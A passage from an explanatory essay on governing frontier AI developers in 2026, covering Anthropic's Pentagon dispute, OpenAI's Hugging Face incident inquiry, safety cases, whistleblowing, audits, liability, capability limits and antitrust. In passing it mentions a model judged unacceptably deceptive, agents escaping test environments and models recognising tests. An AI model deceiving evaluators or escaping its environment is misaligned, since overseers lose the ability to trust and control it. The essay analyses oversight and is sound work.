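The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills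 Kramer.

Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion a year it was earning by the end of July 2026. The designation could cost the company far more, because it discourages other companies that sell to the Pentagon from using Claude.

Conviction explains Anthropic's behaviour better than it explains OpenAI's. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by dropping both limits, as the government was pushing it to do. Its reputation may have mattered too, since customers and staff who had chosen Anthropic for its principles might have left if it gave way. Only the limit on fully autonomous weapons was mainly about accidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, whereas the objection to surveillance concerned civil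 liberties.

It is less clear whether the refusal made anyone safer. The Pentagon can buy models from other developers, so the refusal may have changed which company's model it uses more than how it uses it. In the same month, Anthropic ended its promise to pause development. Perhaps it could hold firm on military use because that limit affected a few customers, while a pause would have held back everything it sells.

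Governments can also impose caution on a developer. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models after the Trump administration ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, Tech Brew reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that government vetting was "not our preferred long term model".

### What the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI

If accidents cost developers enough, their other goals would favour safety too. OpenAI used about 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips and searched more than 7 billion log entries to find out what its agents had done. According to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, and $7 million is a reasonable guess. OpenAI earned $7 million in less than two and a half hours in the second quarter. It may not have spent any extra money, because it could have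 diverted the computing power from research.

The effect on investors could be much larger. If OpenAI listed at a value of $1 trillion, a 1 percent lower share price would cost its shareholders $10 billion, more than a thousand times the likely cost of the investigation. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to convince investors that it could operate responsibly. This gave it an incentive to make real improvements if investors could recognise them. If they couldn't, it also had an incentive to play down bad news, as Cruise did after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

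### Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

In September, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* raised the question of what technology leaders had to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. A warning can advertise a model's power and give its developer more influence over the rules, and large developers may prefer rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but worried that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit.

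Yicai quoted an internet user who wondered whether "safety" would become the standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders have trouble telling a safety pause from a failed run. But OpenAI chose an unflattering explanation. Shortly before a planned share sale, it said publicly that its newest model was unacceptably deceptive, when it could have said that the model needed more work.

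A warning that benefits a company can also be true, so we learn little from the company's motive. We learn more by asking whether the company would accept someone else's decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its choice but argues that no private company should be responsible for making it. The next unsafe model might be one that customers badly want.

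### Authority to stop

Most proposed remedies either change what a company loses by going ahead or give the decision to someone with less to gain. After the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to decide on all waivers of technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. By contrast, OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

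The authority to stop a release is of little use to reviewers who are penalised for using it. For example, a reviewer might think that a release has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident costing $1 billion, and that stopping it to investigate would cost $10 million. Going ahead has an expected cost of $50 million, so the reviewer should stop the release. But in 19 cases out of 20 no accident would have happened anyway, and the reviewer will appear to have wasted $10 million. If managers judge reviewers by such outcomes, reviewers will soon stop blocking releases.

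A developer can protect its reviewers by not tying their pay to releases and by judging each decision to stop on what they knew at the time. These measures cost very little, but they require leaders to tolerate many stops that turn out to be unnecessary, and the same leaders usually appoint the reviewers.

### A burden of proof on those who want to proceed

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to write a "safety case", a reasoned argument that an installation is safe enough, which the regulator has to accept before the installation can operate. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as it had once been at NASA.

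Such an argument can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was riddled with errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as box-ticking, when the safety case should have guarded against that assumption.

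Safety is also harder to prove for AI. If a model misbehaves at random in a proportion *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer therefore needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*. For a rate of one failure in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 such tests. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day.

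Those tests are good evidence only if they resemble real use and the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Barez points out that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training it to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. A burden of proof delays release when safety is in doubt, but it can't guarantee safety, so it works best alongside safeguards that limit the damage when the proof is wrong.

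### Protected reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The American authorities responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports of near misses since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA has no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the airlines. AI developers have the same problem that United and TWA had, since one company's agents can find a way out of a test environment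 months before a rival's do.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers. It forbids developers from punishing staff who assess catastrophic risks for reporting them to the authorities or to managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would probably not have covered much of the conduct in dispute when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, because sharing material with outside experts is different from reporting a danger to a regulator.

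Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees to report problems. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had revealed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities. In health care, where the law lets whistleblowers keep part of any money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Similar rewards for reporting concerns about AI might also attract weak complaints, because a safety concern may be a judgement that reasonable colleagues reject, whereas fraud leaves false accounts as evidence.

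### Independent investigation

The NTSB, which investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, can demand documents and question witnesses, but it doesn't regulate or punish companies. American law also bars its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. No agency has a comparable role for accidents in AI laboratories. OpenAI chose who would investigate the Hugging Face incident and which week of events the investigators would cover.

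Flying has grown far safer since such investigations became routine. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training contributed too, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from investigations. But investigators often identified the faults that led to the new equipment and training.

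Slow investigations are a problem for AI. The NTSB took twenty months to investigate the Tempe crash. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, so an inquiry of that length would describe models that nobody uses any more. Investigators could publish early findings within weeks. Organisational causes, such as unclear rules about who may stop a run, would also stay relevant for longer than technical ones, because releasing a new model does not remove them.

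### Outside audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. They describe four levels of assurance, from short examinations of particular systems to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because many relevant details are secret for good reasons.

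Evaluators who depend on the company they test may be reluctant to find fault. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

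This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment rules out the explanation that cleaner plants chose more honest auditors. Auditing AI is harder, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke from a chimney. The payment rule would still be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose each developer's auditor.

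Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a larger role, as Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes.

| Proposal | Supporters | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing it | The body would test advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties in the House of Representatives | OpenAI | Developers would have to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
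| Embedded evaluators | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Teams with "employee-like access" would check whether developers keep their safety commitments |
| Testing by rivals | Elon Musk of SpaceXAI | Developers, including Chinese ones, would test one another's models |

Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers fund it, and a government agency supervises it. If rivals tested one another's systems, they would not be tempted to be lenient with a client, but they would have a reason to exaggerate faults and would see one another's secrets.

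Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour alone. She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find, and clear responsibilities, so that evaluation doesn't become "a checkbox exercise". None of the supporters' positions that Rubio-Licht reports would give evaluators the power to block a release. Without that power, evaluators would have the same problem as the ethics staff who could only persuade.

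Inspectors with legal powers have measurably reduced injuries in ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with similar ones it had not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The inspectors knew what a dangerous machine looks like, but AI evaluators don't yet have equivalent knowledge of AI systems.

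### Liability and insurance

Liability would make developers take more account of the harm they cause to others. The injury statistics offer some support for this, since the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker at firms whose insurance premiums depended more on their claims. Insurers can also demand precautions before they provide cover, but they have competing goals too. The reinsurance company Perrow describes, for example, cut its inspectors.

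No company can fully pay for a catastrophe whose costs exceed its assets. American nuclear law deals with part of this problem by making reactor owners insure one another. Each must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about how the others run their plants. Leading AI developers could accept a similar arrangement. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, so the public would still bear any costs above the cap.

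Insurers set premiums from past losses, and few serious AI losses are on record, so they could charge too little to cover a rare disaster or refuse to cover it. Liability and insurance are likely to do more to prevent frequent, moderate harms than to prevent the accidents developers fear most.

### Joint limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call such limits necessary for people to keep control of their own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind less careful ones.

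OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. A more capable model usually has a lower figure. (In practice models predict fragments of words, and developers must use the same text to get comparable results.)

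Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make an agent far better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, they don't specify where that limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it or what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI has also promised to work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

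Experience in older industries suggests that voluntary standards need penalties. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal gas leak. King and Lenox (2000) found that, while the programme had no real sanctions, its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Nuclear utilities gave more power to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect and grade every American nuclear plant, and the grades go to the heads of the other utilities. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

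The nuclear utilities had two advantages over AI developers. Each knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry, and few competed for the same customers. AI developers compete directly, and some may expect to gain customers from a rival's accident. Even a well-designed agreement among them might not last without governments to enforce it, especially if Chinese developers did not join.

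### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives who separately call for a slowdown in public haven't necessarily made one.

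A safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the court refused to weigh public safety against the benefits of competition. Agreements to slow development can also harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the conspiracy.

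Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing incident details, which does little to reduce competition, from agreeing on when to release models, which clearly reduces it. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

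### The cost of waiting

Every measure that delays a release also delays its benefits. Carpenter and colleagues had linked drug-review deadlines to safety problems, but Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals under those deadlines had saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that regulators later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. On those figures, slower reviews would have prevented some harm but left patients worse off overall.

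How long a delay is justified depends on how bad the worst mistake could be. Regulators can withdraw a dangerous drug, and even a terrible one harms a limited number of people. If a model could cause a much larger disaster, a small reduction in that risk could justify a long delay. Few AI releases carry that risk, and a chatbot that explains tax forms should not be delayed as long as an agent that can break into computer networks.

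The measures also differ in how much delay they cause. Near-miss reporting, whistleblower protection and accident investigation cause almost none, while compulsory testing before release delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants developers to take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period, according to Axios. That would delay safe models less, but outsiders can check a fixed waiting period more easily.
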